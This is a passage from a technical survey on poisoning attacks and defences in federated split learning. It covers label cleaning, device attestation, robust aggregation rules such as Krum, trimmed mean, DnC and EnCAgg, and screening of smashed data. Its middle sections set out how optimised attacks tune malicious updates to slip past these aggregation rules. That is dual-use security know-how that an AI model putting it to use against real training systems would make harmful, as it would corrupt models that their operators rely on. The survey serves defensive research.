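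The neighbour vote did well in its original tests against an attacker who ignored the defence. Paudice and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 examples from each of three datasets and flipped the labels that did the most damage. With 20% of labels flipped, the error rose by factors of 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5. With cleaning, it stayed close to its level without poisoning on two datasets and rose very slightly on the third. The most damaging flips tend to lie far from the boundary between classes, where the neighbours agree and correction is easiest. The method also needed a small trusted validation set to choose $k$, and it slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Paudice and colleagues left colluding attack points to future work.

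On a single device, the vote is even easier to evade. If the device gives every example the same label, as in Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's strongest attack, every neighbourhood is unanimous and the cleaner changes nothing. The same holds if the device swaps two classes completely. A cleaner that compares a device's labels only with each other can't detect labels that are consistently wrong.

### DepoisoningFSL

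The best-known attempt to bring this idea to federated split learning, at least by name, is DepoisoningFSL, which Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Split Learning Model for Industry 5.0*, designed for industrial edge devices. (This is a different group from the Khan and colleagues who measured the effect of the cut layer.) It adds two further models to the neighbour vote: linear regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The algorithm runs as follows:

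1. Train the nearest-neighbour model on the possibly poisoned data, predict every label, and replace the labels with the predictions.
2. Train linear regression on the relabelled data and replace the labels again.
3. Train a random forest on the result and replace them a third time.
4. Train a second nearest-neighbour model on that version and predict the labels once more.
5. Separately, train linear regression and a random forest on the original data and predict its labels.
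6. Take two majority votes, one among the three models trained on the original data and one among the three trained on relabelled data.
7. Keep the vote with the lower loss.

The last step is hardest to assess because Khan, Kumar and colleagues do not say which labels the loss compares the votes with. If it uses the labels the device received, it will tend to favour the vote that preserves more of the poison. Koh and colleagues showed that poisoned points can have low loss under a poisoned model, so low loss is a poor sign of clean data. Another weakness is that the models predict labels for the same examples they trained on, and a random forest will often reproduce labels it has memorised, including false ones. Paudice and colleagues exclude each example from its own vote, but the published steps of DepoisoningFSL do not include this precaution.

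The experiments used four tabular datasets with two classes each. Two are small medical sets, with 800 heart patients and 768 diabetes patients. The other two hold about 59,000 records each from a weather sensor and a GPS tracker. The attacker flipped between 0 and 25% of labels at random. The only comparison was with a nearest-neighbour defence attributed to Paudice and colleagues. These are the accuracies in per cent:

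| Dataset | Neighbour defence, no poison | DepoisoningFSL, no poison | Neighbour defence, 25% poison | DepoisoningFSL, 25% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 94.1 | 93.6 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Diabetes | 73.8 | 84.1 | 60.5 | 84.1 |
| IoT_Weather | 95.5 | 98.8 | 78.5 | 85.0 |
| IoT_GPS_Tracker | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 85.7 |

DepoisoningFSL is more accurate than the baseline on every dataset at a 25% poisoning rate, but the margin overstates its resistance to poison. On IoT_Weather it leads by 6.5 points under attack and by 3.3 points with no attack, so about half the lead comes from a better classifier. Its accuracy there still drops by 13.8 points under attack, compared with 17.0 for the baseline. On the GPS data, its accuracy drops by 14.3 points and the baseline's by 15.9. Accuracy would fall much less if the method removed most of the flipped labels.

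The baseline also does suspiciously badly. At 20% flips it loses between 12.6 and 14.9 points on the four datasets, while Paudice and colleagues found almost no loss at that level under an attack designed to do more damage than random flipping. The results are compatible because the datasets differ, but a poorly chosen $k$ or threshold could explain the baseline's losses, and the paper gives neither value. It also doesn't include a run without a defence, which would have shown how much either method helps.

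The diabetes result should be set aside because the table probably contains a copying error. Accuracy falls steadily from 84.11% with no poison to 75.91% at 20%, then returns to 84.11% at 25%, where the other three measures are also identical to their poison-free values. The improvement over the baseline at 25% poison is 18.92% in the text, 14% in the conclusion and 39% when calculated from the table. The figure in the text implies an accuracy of about 72%, which would fit the trend.

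The heart results have a different problem. With labels of 0 and 1, each prediction is off by either 0 or 1, so the mean absolute error should equal the share of wrong predictions. An accuracy of 80% should give an error of 0.20, but Khan, Kumar and colleagues report 0.022. Their root mean squared error of 0.15 fits the reported 0.022, since $0.15^2 \approx 0.022$. The accuracy and the errors would be consistent if the model left about 18% of patients unclassified and the accuracy counted them as wrong. One of the paper's formulas contains a term for unclassified instances, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. The two sensor datasets come much closer to passing this check. IoT_Weather has an error of 0.136 where 0.150 would be expected, which makes it the more credible result.

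Even those results provide little evidence about federated split learning. The published algorithm runs the cleaner on each edge node in each round and keeps track of the lowest loss. It has no cut layer, smashed data or server model, and the background section describes ordinary federated learning. The paper doesn't report how many devices the experiments used or how the data was divided among them. The experiments are best read as a test, on four tables, of label cleaning that could be done before any kind of training.

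### Correcting labels in a divided network

A more recent method, *SplitFed-CL* (Hafezi Kafshgari, Hadizadeh and Saeedi, 2026), does run in a network split between device and server. It corrects the outlines that annotators draw on medical images. Each client trains a "student" model, and a "teacher" built from the average of all clients' models checks the labels. If both models have a loss above a shared threshold on an image, the client treats that image's label as unreliable. In the disputed areas, it then replaces the label with the student's prediction if the student is at least 90% confident, or with the teacher's if only the teacher is. Otherwise it keeps the original label.

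The teacher brings in knowledge from other clients, so in principle it can expose a mistake that one device makes consistently. On ultrasound images divided among four clients, the researchers distorted 20, 50, 80 and 0% of the labels, and the method flagged 18.8, 45.6, 74.8 and 0.4%. The final model improved only slightly. Its mean overlap with the true outlines was 0.9475 with plain averaging, 0.9537 with the new method without label correction, and 0.9592 with the full method. The results on skin images look better, but they need an explanation before anyone relies on them, because the row for the full method nearly duplicates the row for plain averaging on clean labels, with identical overlap and two other measures that differ by only 0.0001.

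Hafezi Kafshgari and colleagues designed their method for honest labeling mistakes. Each client reports how many reliable examples it has and its average loss on them, and the server gives more weight to clients with more reliable data and lower loss. A hostile client could invent both numbers to gain influence over the merged model. There is also little research in this area. Hafezi Kafshgari and colleagues know of only one earlier SplitFed method for noisy labels, QA-SplitFed from 2023, and do not mention DepoisoningFSL.

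### Who checks the device

Every cleaner that runs on the client has the same weakness. An attacker who controls the device can switch the cleaner off, or clean one dataset and train on another. Even if the cleaner works perfectly, the attacker can falsify the smashed data and the weights afterwards. DepoisoningFSL avoids the issue by assuming that the attacker corrupts training data but doesn't interfere with the learning process. The main server can filter samples, but it receives them only as smashed data.

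One defense is to install a separate validator on each device. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks On a Federated Learning Edge Computing Network* (Doku and Rawat, 2021) describes a validator called a facilitator, a small program that the operator installs on every device that joins. The facilitator examines the text and topics of the local data, along with the device's record in earlier checks. It uses a classifier trained on known clean and poisoned data to judge whether the labels are sound. It sends the server only a yes or a no, which protects privacy.

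In a test on IMDB reviews, the facilitator judged 18 of 25 datasets correctly (72%), but 25 is too few to estimate its accuracy closely. It did worst when many labels were false, perhaps because a dataset with nearly all its labels flipped is consistent again. The operator needs curated examples that resemble each device's real data, and has to trust the device's owner not to tamper with the program. Doku and Rawat describe no way to prevent tampering or to ensure that the data used in training is the data the facilitator approved.

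*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), a defence for ordinary federated learning, uses a simpler check that can catch consistent label flips. Each device measures the shared model's accuracy on its own labels and reports that one number. The server lowers its trust in devices that score below average and expels those whose trust is repeatedly too low. With 40% of devices hostile and every label swapped according to a fixed pattern, it expelled all the hostile devices and no honest ones within 18 rounds, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The check adds about 11% to a device's computation, or about 1% if it uses a tenth of the data.

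Rahman and colleagues state that the method cannot detect a falsified report and so needs protected code on the device. They give no bound on the damage from partial flips. The method could also expel an honest client with unusual data. In federated split learning with shared labels, the main server could probably do without the report, since it already compares its predictions with each client's labels. A U-shaped system, in which clients keep their labels, would still depend on the client's report.

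Kuchida (2025), in *Edge Intelligence on Command*, tried to detect poisoning from the processor load, memory use and temperature of ten Raspberry Pi 4 boards. In split learning, a classifier using a single index of how often these readings shifted distinguished poisoned from clean training rounds with 81% accuracy. The signal was less consistent for flipped labels than for altered images, which is unsurprising because a device does the same arithmetic on a batch whether or not its labels are correct. In one trial with seven poisoned devices, their average index was no higher than that of the clean devices. Kuchida assumes that the attacker can't interfere with the monitoring.

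Remote attestation is the most direct defense against tampering. The device uses a key locked in its hardware to sign a record of the code it ran, and the server checks the record before accepting the result. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system that does this for ordinary federated learning. Sentinel requires a protected area in the processor, such as ARM TrustZone, training code modified to log its steps, and a server that verifies every report. On a Raspberry Pi 5, it increased training time by 9 to 20% and memory use by less than 1%.

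Sentinel reduced the attack success rate to zero in every targeted test, but those attacks hijacked the training program or replaced its updates while it ran. Sentinel makes the dataset read-only before training starts, so it also preserves any labels that are already false. An attacker can still poison the data by relabeling the files beforehand or putting a fake sign in front of the camera. An operator could attest the data-cleaning code along with the training code so that the attacker can't skip it, but clustered and consistent label flips would still get through. In a split network, the signed record would also have to cover the smashed data and labels in every batch, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

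## Merging client models so that outliers count for less

Even with checks on the devices, the federation server has to merge client models that it cannot fully trust. Plain averaging is a poor way to do this. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single hostile client can set any weighted average to any value if it knows what the others sent. Suppose four honest clients change one weight in the model by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which gives a mean of 1.05. A fifth client can make the mean zero by sending −4.2. A cruder attack, sending 10, raises the mean to 2.84.

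Robust aggregation rules limit this power by reducing or removing the influence of outliers. They usually work on each client's update, the difference between the model weights it returns and those it received. Below, $n$ is the number of clients in the round and $f$ is the number of hostile ones.

### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest robust rules treat every weight separately. If $x_k^i$ is client $i$'s update to weight $k$, the coordinate-wise median is

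$$g_k = \mathrm{median}(x_k^1, \dots, x_k^n)$$

and the trimmed mean is

$$g_k = \frac{1}{n-2b} \sum_{i \in U_k} x_k^i$$

where $U_k$ is what remains after the server drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values.

When the attacker sends 10, the median is 1.1. The trimmed mean with $b=1$ drops 0.9 and 10, also giving 1.1. If a careful attacker sends 0.85 to keep the weight low, both rules give 1.0. Each result is only 0.05 from the honest clients' mean. Sending −1,000 would also give 1.0, because both rules limit how far one client can move this weight.

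So 0.85 does no more damage than −1,000, but it looks like an honest value, so the server has no reason to expel the client, which can do the same thing every round. Plain averaging would have given 1.01, slightly better than either robust rule. If the honest updates never changed, the weight would move by 100 over 100 rounds instead of 105. In real training, the honest clients start each round from the merged model, so they partly correct the error. *PoisonedFL* (2024) argues that earlier attacks neglected consistency across rounds, and its own attack pushes in the same direction every round.

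The median stops working when half the clients in a round are hostile. The trimmed mean needs $b \ge f$, where $b$ is the number of values the server drops from each end and $f$ is the number of hostile clients. If a second client also sends 10 and the server still drops only one value from each end, the trimmed mean rises to 3.3, while the median moves only to 1.15.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how large the remaining error is when each client holds $N$ examples drawn from the same distribution. For the trimmed mean and a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, it is of order

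$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of weights. No rule can do better in that setting. The median has an extra term of order $1/N$, which matters when devices hold little data. Adding devices shrinks the second term but leaves the first alone if the malicious fraction stays the same. Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, and clients' data is rarely IID, so the formula is a guide to what drives the error and can't predict its size.

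### Krum and Bulyan

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. It gives client $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $V_i$ is the client's full update and $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. Leaving distant updates out of the score is essential. If the server measured the distance to all of them, some hostile clients could send huge values to move the overall centre, and another could send that centre and win.

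In the example, Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours. When the attacker sends 10, the updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie with a score of 0.02, and the server takes the lower-numbered client. When the attacker sends 0.85, the honest update 0.9 gains a close neighbour, which lowers its score to 0.0125. This is the lowest of the five scores, so Krum picks that update. Although it comes from an honest client, it is 0.15 below the honest mean, three times the error of the median.

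Krum needs $n > 2f+2$, and its proof also requires honest updates to be accurate. The typical error of one honest update must be smaller than the length of the true gradient divided by

$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

With 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, $\eta$ is about 36, so the proof requires an honest update to be off by less than 3% of the gradient's length. Devices that train on small batches will rarely meet this condition, especially late in training, when the gradient is short. Krum may still work when the condition isn't met, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

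Relying on one client also wastes what the others learned. Multi-Krum picks several updates in turn and averages them. Engineers have long preferred it, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove it robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic cases.

Bulyan, from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), combines selection with trimming. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server first uses a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select $\theta = n-2f$ updates. For each weight it then averages the $\beta = \theta-2f$ selected values closest to their median:

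$$g_k = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{x \in M_k} x$$

where $M_k$ is the set of those values. Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f+3$, so the five clients in the example are too few to tolerate even one attacker. With seven, the server would select five updates and average three values per weight.

These limits matter on small edge systems. In a round of ten clients, Bulyan's guarantee covers one hostile client, Krum's covers three, and the median can cope with four. The survey *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) criticises Krum and Bulyan for needing too much computation, because they compare every pair of clients. That criticism is fair with thousands of clients, but 20 devices make only 190 pairs, so computation matters less on small systems.

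### Trusted data and the main direction of variation

A server with some clean data of its own can do without an honest majority. *FLTrust* (2020) has the server train on a small trusted dataset, of around 100 examples, to produce its own update $g_0$. It weights each client's update $g_i$ by how well its direction agrees with $g_0$, and rescales it to the same length:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i t_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i}{\sum_i t_i}, \qquad t_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr)$$

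An update that points away from the server's is ignored. When updates are single numbers, all positive ones have the same direction, so if the server's update is 1.0, the attacker's 10 and 0.85 both become 1.0. When updates contain more numbers, an attacker can still change the direction of the merged update. If four honest updates point exactly the server's way and an attacker sends one at 45 degrees, the merged update shifts sideways by about a tenth of the server update's length. The rule also fails if the trusted data is poisoned or doesn't resemble what the clients hold.

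DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, comes from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. It rests on the idea that a harmful group of updates has to differ from the honest ones along some direction, and that this direction will show up as the one in which updates vary most. The server proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random subset of the weights (10,000 in the experiments) and keep only those entries of each update.
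2. Subtract the mean $\mu$ and find the direction $v$ along which the updates vary most.
3. Give each client the score $s_i = \langle x_i - \mu, v\rangle^2$, its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Drop the highest scores, as many as there are presumed attackers.
5. Optionally repeat with other subsets, then average the full updates of the clients that passed every time.

Against the crude attack, DnC drops the 10 and returns 1.05, the exact mean of the honest updates. When the attacker sends 0.85 instead, DnC does worse than the median. The mean of the five updates is then 1.01, and the honest 1.2 lies farthest from it, so DnC drops that update, keeps the attacker's and returns 0.96.

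| Rule | Attacker sends 10 | Attacker sends 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.84 | 1.01 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 (tied with 1.1) | 0.9 |
| DnC, one client dropped | 1.05 | 0.96 |

One weight and five clients are a harsh test for a method built for thousands of weights, but the theory predicts this failure. DnC can separate the two groups reliably if their means $\mu_B$ and $\mu_M$ satisfy

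$$\lVert \mu_B - \mu_M \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the malicious fraction and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within each group. For the example, that means a distance of at least 0.61 from the honest mean. The crude attacker is far outside that limit and the careful one well inside it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that poison too close to detect is also too weak to matter, which is a claim about experiments and needs testing on each kind of data.

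### The largest deviation a rule will accept

The same paper turns careful poisoning into an optimisation problem. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* had already formulated attacks on four robust rules this way, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr search more thoroughly for the strongest one. The attacker averages the honest updates it knows to get $\nabla^b$, chooses a harmful direction $\nabla^p$, and has every hostile client send

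$$\nabla^m = \nabla^b + \gamma \nabla^p$$

It then looks for the $\gamma$ that pushes the merged result as far as possible from the honest average:

$$\max_{\gamma}\ \bigl\lVert \nabla^b - F(\nabla^m, \dots, \nabla^m, \nabla_{f+1}, \dots, \nabla_n) \bigr\rVert$$

Here $F$ is the server's aggregation rule, and the hostile clients are numbered first. The attacker runs its own copy of $F$, starts with a large $\gamma$, reduces it until the attack succeeds, and then searches in ever smaller steps for the largest value that still works. The attack succeeds against Krum if the server chooses the hostile update, and against Multi-Krum if all the hostile updates are among those the server averages. The direction can be the reverse of the honest average, the reversed signs of that average, or the negative of each weight's standard deviation. This choice greatly changes the attack's effect. On MNIST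 with Krum, one direction improved the model's accuracy by 4.7 points and another cut it by 24.1 points.

An attacker who doesn't know the merging rule can instead limit how far the hostile update is from the honest ones. Min-Max keeps it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum similarly limits the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates. Both attacks get their strength from the model having many weights, and in the one-weight example both would send 0.9, the same as an honest client.

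Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them hostile, in ordinary federated learning. The table gives test accuracy without an attack and the accuracy drop, in points, under the strongest attack in each case:

| Rule | No attack | Drop, attacker knows rule and honest updates | Drop, attacker knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 36.8 | 31.7 |
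| Bulyan | 66.9% | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5% | 40.9 | 39.5 |
| DnC | 67.6% | 6.1 | not reported |

The number of hostile clients was within the limit of every rule, including Bulyan's, so meeting the condition on $n$ and $f$ does not guarantee a useful model. A proof of convergence establishes only that training settles, and a neural network can settle on many poor solutions. Keeping the honest updates secret hardly helped either. An attacker who knew the trimmed mean was in use but had to estimate the honest updates from the data on its own devices still lowered accuracy by 45.0 points.

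DnC's result is impressive because the 6.1-point loss came from an attack designed against it, and the attacker knew everything except which weights the server would sample. But the clients' data was IID. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, an attacker who knew the honest updates reduced DnC's accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. The worst attacks left the trimmed mean at 57.0% and the median at 46.9%. When the attacker did not know the honest updates, DnC was again the best, at 73.9%. The paper lists Krum as the best older rule in that case, at 66.4%, but its table includes a stronger attack that reduces Krum to 61.3%.

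### Why large models and uneven data give the attacker room

Distances between honest updates grow with the number of weights. Suppose a client model has 10,000 weights and honest updates vary by about 0.1 in each. Two honest updates are then about $0.1 \times \sqrt{2 \times 10{,}000} \approx 14$ apart. An attacker can be off by 10 in one weight, match the honest average in all the others, and still be no farther from the honest updates than they are from one another. In a model this size, the crude attacker's value of 10 from the example would pass Krum, because it is only 8.95 from the honest mean.

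*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* identified this weakness, and Bulyan's trimming step is meant to remove such spikes. An attacker can respond by making smaller changes across all the weights. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) shifts each weight by a modest number of standard deviations, which gets past both Krum and the trimmed mean. It also gets past Bulyan, which consists of those two steps.

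Rules that handle each weight separately can become less accurate as the model grows, because small biases in many weights add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares their error with the best achievable when the only assumption is that the spread of honest gradients is bounded by $\sigma$ in every direction. For a malicious fraction $\varepsilon$ and $d$ weights, the median and trimmed mean can have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, while the optimum is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. By that measure, shrinking the client model from a million weights to 10,000 reduces the gap between these rules and the optimum from a factor of 1,000 to 100. This fits the experiments of Khan and colleagues, in which a shallower cut reduced the damage under both rules. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust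 Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the two rules as simple, fast and good in low dimensions.

Non-IID data widens the gap between honest clients, which has much the same effect. Suppose the four honest updates are 0.2, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.9. Their mean is still 1.05, but an attacker who sends 0.1 now gets a median of 0.8 and a trimmed mean of 0.77. The bias is at least five times what it was. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made the data on MNIST and a shopping dataset more uneven, every attack they tried did more damage. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the differences between clients to measure what an attacker can do, and warns against treating existing defences as secure.

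Uneven data hinders the attacker in one way, by making other clients' updates harder to guess. Krum lost 30.0 points on FEMNIST when the attacker knew both the rule and the honest updates, but 2.9 under the attack tailored to Krum when the attacker knew only the rule. Encrypting each client's connection to the federation server is therefore worthwhile, though the benefit would be small on IID data.

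### Rules that start from known clients

Some recent rules try to work without an honest majority by giving the server a few clients it knows to be honest. The most fully tested of these is *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built Sentinel). The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most. It then measures the distances between the known honest clients' updates in that plane and uses one of the smaller distances as a radius $\varepsilon$. With five known clients, the default is the second smallest of the ten distances.

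The server then groups updates by linking those no more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and keeps the group that contains the known honest clients or lies nearest to them. To stop a chain of hostile updates from extending the group too far, it discards members more than $3\varepsilon$ from every known honest client. Honest clients with unusual data may still end up outside the group, so a small neural network generates artificial points around its edge. The server then repeats the grouping, using these points to link such clients to the group, and leaves the artificial points out of the final average.

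In the running example, suppose 1.0 and 1.1 are known to be honest, which makes the radius 0.1, and the server accepts groups this small. It would reject 10. It would accept 0.85, which is only 0.05 from 0.9, and return 1.01. EnCAgg doesn't catch the careful attacker either, but it doesn't discard honest clients.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with older rules on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 network and 20 clients. The attack in this table is Min-Max, and the figures are test accuracies:

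| Rule | No attack | Up to 10% hostile | Up to 60% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.03% | 43.29% | 15.60% |
| Krum | 73.46% | 71.36% | 17.09% |
| Median | 62.13% | 32.63% | 17.15% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.19% | 38.19% | 17.09% |
| FLTrust | 80.56% | 53.44% | 18.95% |
| EnCAgg | 81.57% | 80.58% | 80.39% |

Two hostile clients were enough to make the median and trimmed mean less accurate than plain averaging. The median also lowered accuracy by 20 points with no attacker, which suggests that clients' updates, each computed from one batch, were too noisy and skewed for it. Khan and colleagues found the median at least as resistant as the trimmed mean in every setting, so the choice between the two depends on the network and how clients train. FLTrust was far less accurate than in its own paper, where it matched plain averaging without an attack even when many clients were hostile.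 The trusted data may explain the difference.

The older rules, apart from FLTrust, all assume an honest majority, which makes the results in the 60% column less surprising. EnCAgg does better because it has extra information, a reference drawn from known clients. An operator who owns a few of the devices and keeps them locked away has that information, but one whose users bring their own phones may not. If an attacker takes over a known client, the reference is compromised too.

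Its weak spot is the part of each update that the two-dimensional picture leaves out. Zhang and colleagues show that a hostile update accepted near an honest one could still differ from it in the full model by a squared distance of up to

$$\gamma^2\varepsilon^2 + 2(n-1)(d-2)\lambda_2$$

where $\gamma$ is the limit of 3 above and $\lambda_2$ is the variance along the second main direction. The second term grows with the number of weights $d$, so the problem of size returns. They also built an attack that hides its changes there. EnCAgg kept 97.51% accuracy with 10% hostile clients and 94.67% with 60%, probably on MNIST, since its CIFAR-10 accuracies never exceed 82%. The attack left plain averaging at 73.11% in the 60% case, though a different attack had reduced it to 12.65% on MNIST, so it was not very destructive.

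### What changes when the model is divided

All the experiments on EnCAgg and DnC used whole networks, with every client sending gradients for the full model. Khan and colleagues and Wan and colleagues tested older rules on divided networks, where Xie and colleagues also used general rules as baselines for HealSplit and TOFD. A newer rule is easy to move to a divided network, but it protects less there than its name suggests.

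Taking the median of the client models does not protect the server model, because the federation server receives only client models. Suppose the client updates are all harmless but one device sends false smashed data, and the main server updates a single server model on each device's batch in turn. If the four honest batches would move a server weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the false batch would move it by 10, the weight moves by about 14.2 instead of 4.2.

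When the main server keeps a copy of the server model for each client, or computes a separate gradient for each, it can apply the same rules to these copies or gradients. In the example, the median would reduce the server's step to 1.1 despite the false batch. This also limits the influence of false labels, which affect the server model through the same gradients. Server gradients are also harder to manipulate than client weights. A client can set its own weights to any values, but the main server computes the server gradients, so an attacker has to find smashed data and labels that produce the gradient it wants.

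The protection is still partial. The joint attack by Wan and colleagues seriously damaged a system whose main server merged gradients from all clients. A hostile client can stay within the accepted range on each server and still do some harm on both. The main server also has to store or process a gradient for every client, which loses part of the benefit of keeping a single server model.

If the two servers independently apply rules that select whole clients, such as Krum, DnC and EnCAgg, they may choose different clients. A device that the main server rejects for strange gradients could still contribute its client model. The servers could avoid this by sharing a list of rejected clients each round and leaving them out of both mergers. This requires only a small change to the protocol, but a mistake on either server could then exclude an honest device from both halves of the model.

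Trusted data is also harder to use. To produce FLTrust's reference update for the client model, the federation server would need gradients from the main server, which holds the remaining layers. The simplest solution is to run one more client on a machine the operator controls, give it the trusted data, and include it in every round. Its client update can serve as the reference on the federation server, and its server gradient as the reference on the main server. A few such clients would also meet EnCAgg's requirement. Both methods still require access to each client's individual update, which encrypted aggregation is designed to prevent.

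For a small edge system with uneven data and no trusted devices, applying the trimmed mean to a small client model is a reasonable starting point, and the median is the alternative to test. DnC is the stronger choice if clients' data is close to IID. If the main server has the resources to compute per-client gradients, it should merge those robustly too. Otherwise, one device can change the larger part of the network without its updates passing through any aggregation rule.

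## Screening smashed data at the server

Besides merging gradients robustly, the main server can inspect smashed data before training on it. Wan and colleagues point out that the server model learns only from smashed data and labels. Altered inputs, false labels and falsified smashed data must therefore all pass through this point. By the time a server merges updates, each client's good and bad samples are already mixed together. Checking earlier lets the server reject individual samples and keep the rest.

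*Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* proposed a filter for malicious smashed data. Two more elaborate screens followed at conferences in 2026. HealSplit, by Xie and Lyu, looks for suspicious clusters of samples and replaces them with artificial samples. TOFD (target-oriented feature decoupling), by Xie and colleagues, compares clients class by class.

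Neither check can detect weights that a client alters after sending its last batch. In the next round, every client starts from the damaged merged model, so the honest clients' smashed data shifts too, and comparing clients with one another doesn't expose the attack. This is a large gap, since poisoned weights did about four times as much damage as falsified smashed data when Wan and colleagues tested the median.

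### Finding clusters of poisoned samples

Hostile clients often use the same attack pattern. Xie and Lyu observed that their poisoned samples therefore tend to form tight clusters with few links to honest data. To find these clusters, HealSplit builds a graph in which each sample of smashed data is a point. It links samples $k$ and $j$ if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, and gives the link the weight

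$$W_{kj} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_k - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the median distance in the graph. Two samples $\sigma$ apart get a weight of 0.61, and two samples $3\sigma$ apart get 0.01.

The server then scores every sample with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who moves around the graph. At each step, the walker follows a random link with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps to a starting point. A sample's score is the share of time the walker spends there, which the server finds by repeating

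$$r_k^{(t+1)} = \alpha \sum_{w \in N(k)} \frac{r_w^{(t)}}{d_w} + (1-\alpha)\,v_k$$

Here $N(k)$ contains the samples linked to $k$, $d_w$ is the number of links at sample $w$, and $v_k$ is the chance that a jump lands on $k$. HealSplit treats low scores as a sign of poisoning, because the walker rarely reaches an isolated cluster.

That reasoning depends on where the jumps land. Suppose eight honest samples link only to each other, and two poisoned samples do the same. If the jumps land on all ten equally often, each poisoned sample settles at a score of 0.1, the same as the honest average, because the walker seldom enters the poisoned pair but can leave only by jumping. If the jumps land only on honest samples, the poisoned scores settle at zero. So the jumps need to land disproportionately on honest samples, but Xie and Lyu don't explain how they choose where the jumps land. An operator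 could use samples from a trusted client.

To separate low scores from normal ones, the server draws a smoothed histogram $\hat f$ of all the scores and sets the threshold at

$$T = \min\left(\arg\min_r \hat f(r),\; Q_\rho\right)$$

The first term is meant to find the gap between the poisoned and honest groups. The second, the $\rho$-th percentile of the scores, limits how many samples the server can flag. If $\rho$ were 10 and a fifth of the samples were poisoned, at least half the poisoned samples would go unflagged. The paper gives neither $\rho$ nor the number of neighbours, so anyone rebuilding the method has to tune both.

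False labels are harder to detect because the graph is computed only from smashed data. A picture of a 3 labelled as a 4 still lies among the other 3s and has a normal score, at least until the false labels have distorted the client model. The server could instead build a separate graph for each label, where the mislabelled 3 would stand apart from the real 4s.

### Replacing the rejected samples

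HealSplit replaces the samples it rejects with artificial smashed data from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces the data and a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. The network trains on the smashed data that passed the screen in the current round. That may be too little data for reliable results, so another network, the student, checks each artificial sample. The server uses only the samples to which the student confidently assigns the intended label.

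The student learns from two teacher networks. The "vanilla" teacher is a small network that is supposed to represent clean data. The second, called the anomaly-influence debiasing (AD) teacher, has the same structure as the server model and learns three tasks at once: whether a sample is poisoned, which client sent it and which class it belongs to. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{AD} = \sum_k \left(\mathcal{L}_a + \lambda_b M_{ab}\,\mathcal{L}_b + \lambda_c M_{ac}\,\mathcal{L}_c\right)$$

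where $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the three tasks, in that order. The factors $M_{ab}$ and $M_{ac}$ depend on the anomaly scores and on how well the tasks' gradients agree. If learning to recognise poison and learning to recognise client 3 change the network in the same direction, client 3's samples get more weight in the second task. The aim is to strengthen the labels that help expose poison and weaken those that hide it.

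The student learns to reproduce both teachers' outputs, a technique called distillation. The server gradually gives more weight to whichever teacher the student matches less well. If the mismatches are 3 and 1, and the formula's scaling factor is 1, the weights move towards 0.62 and 0.38.

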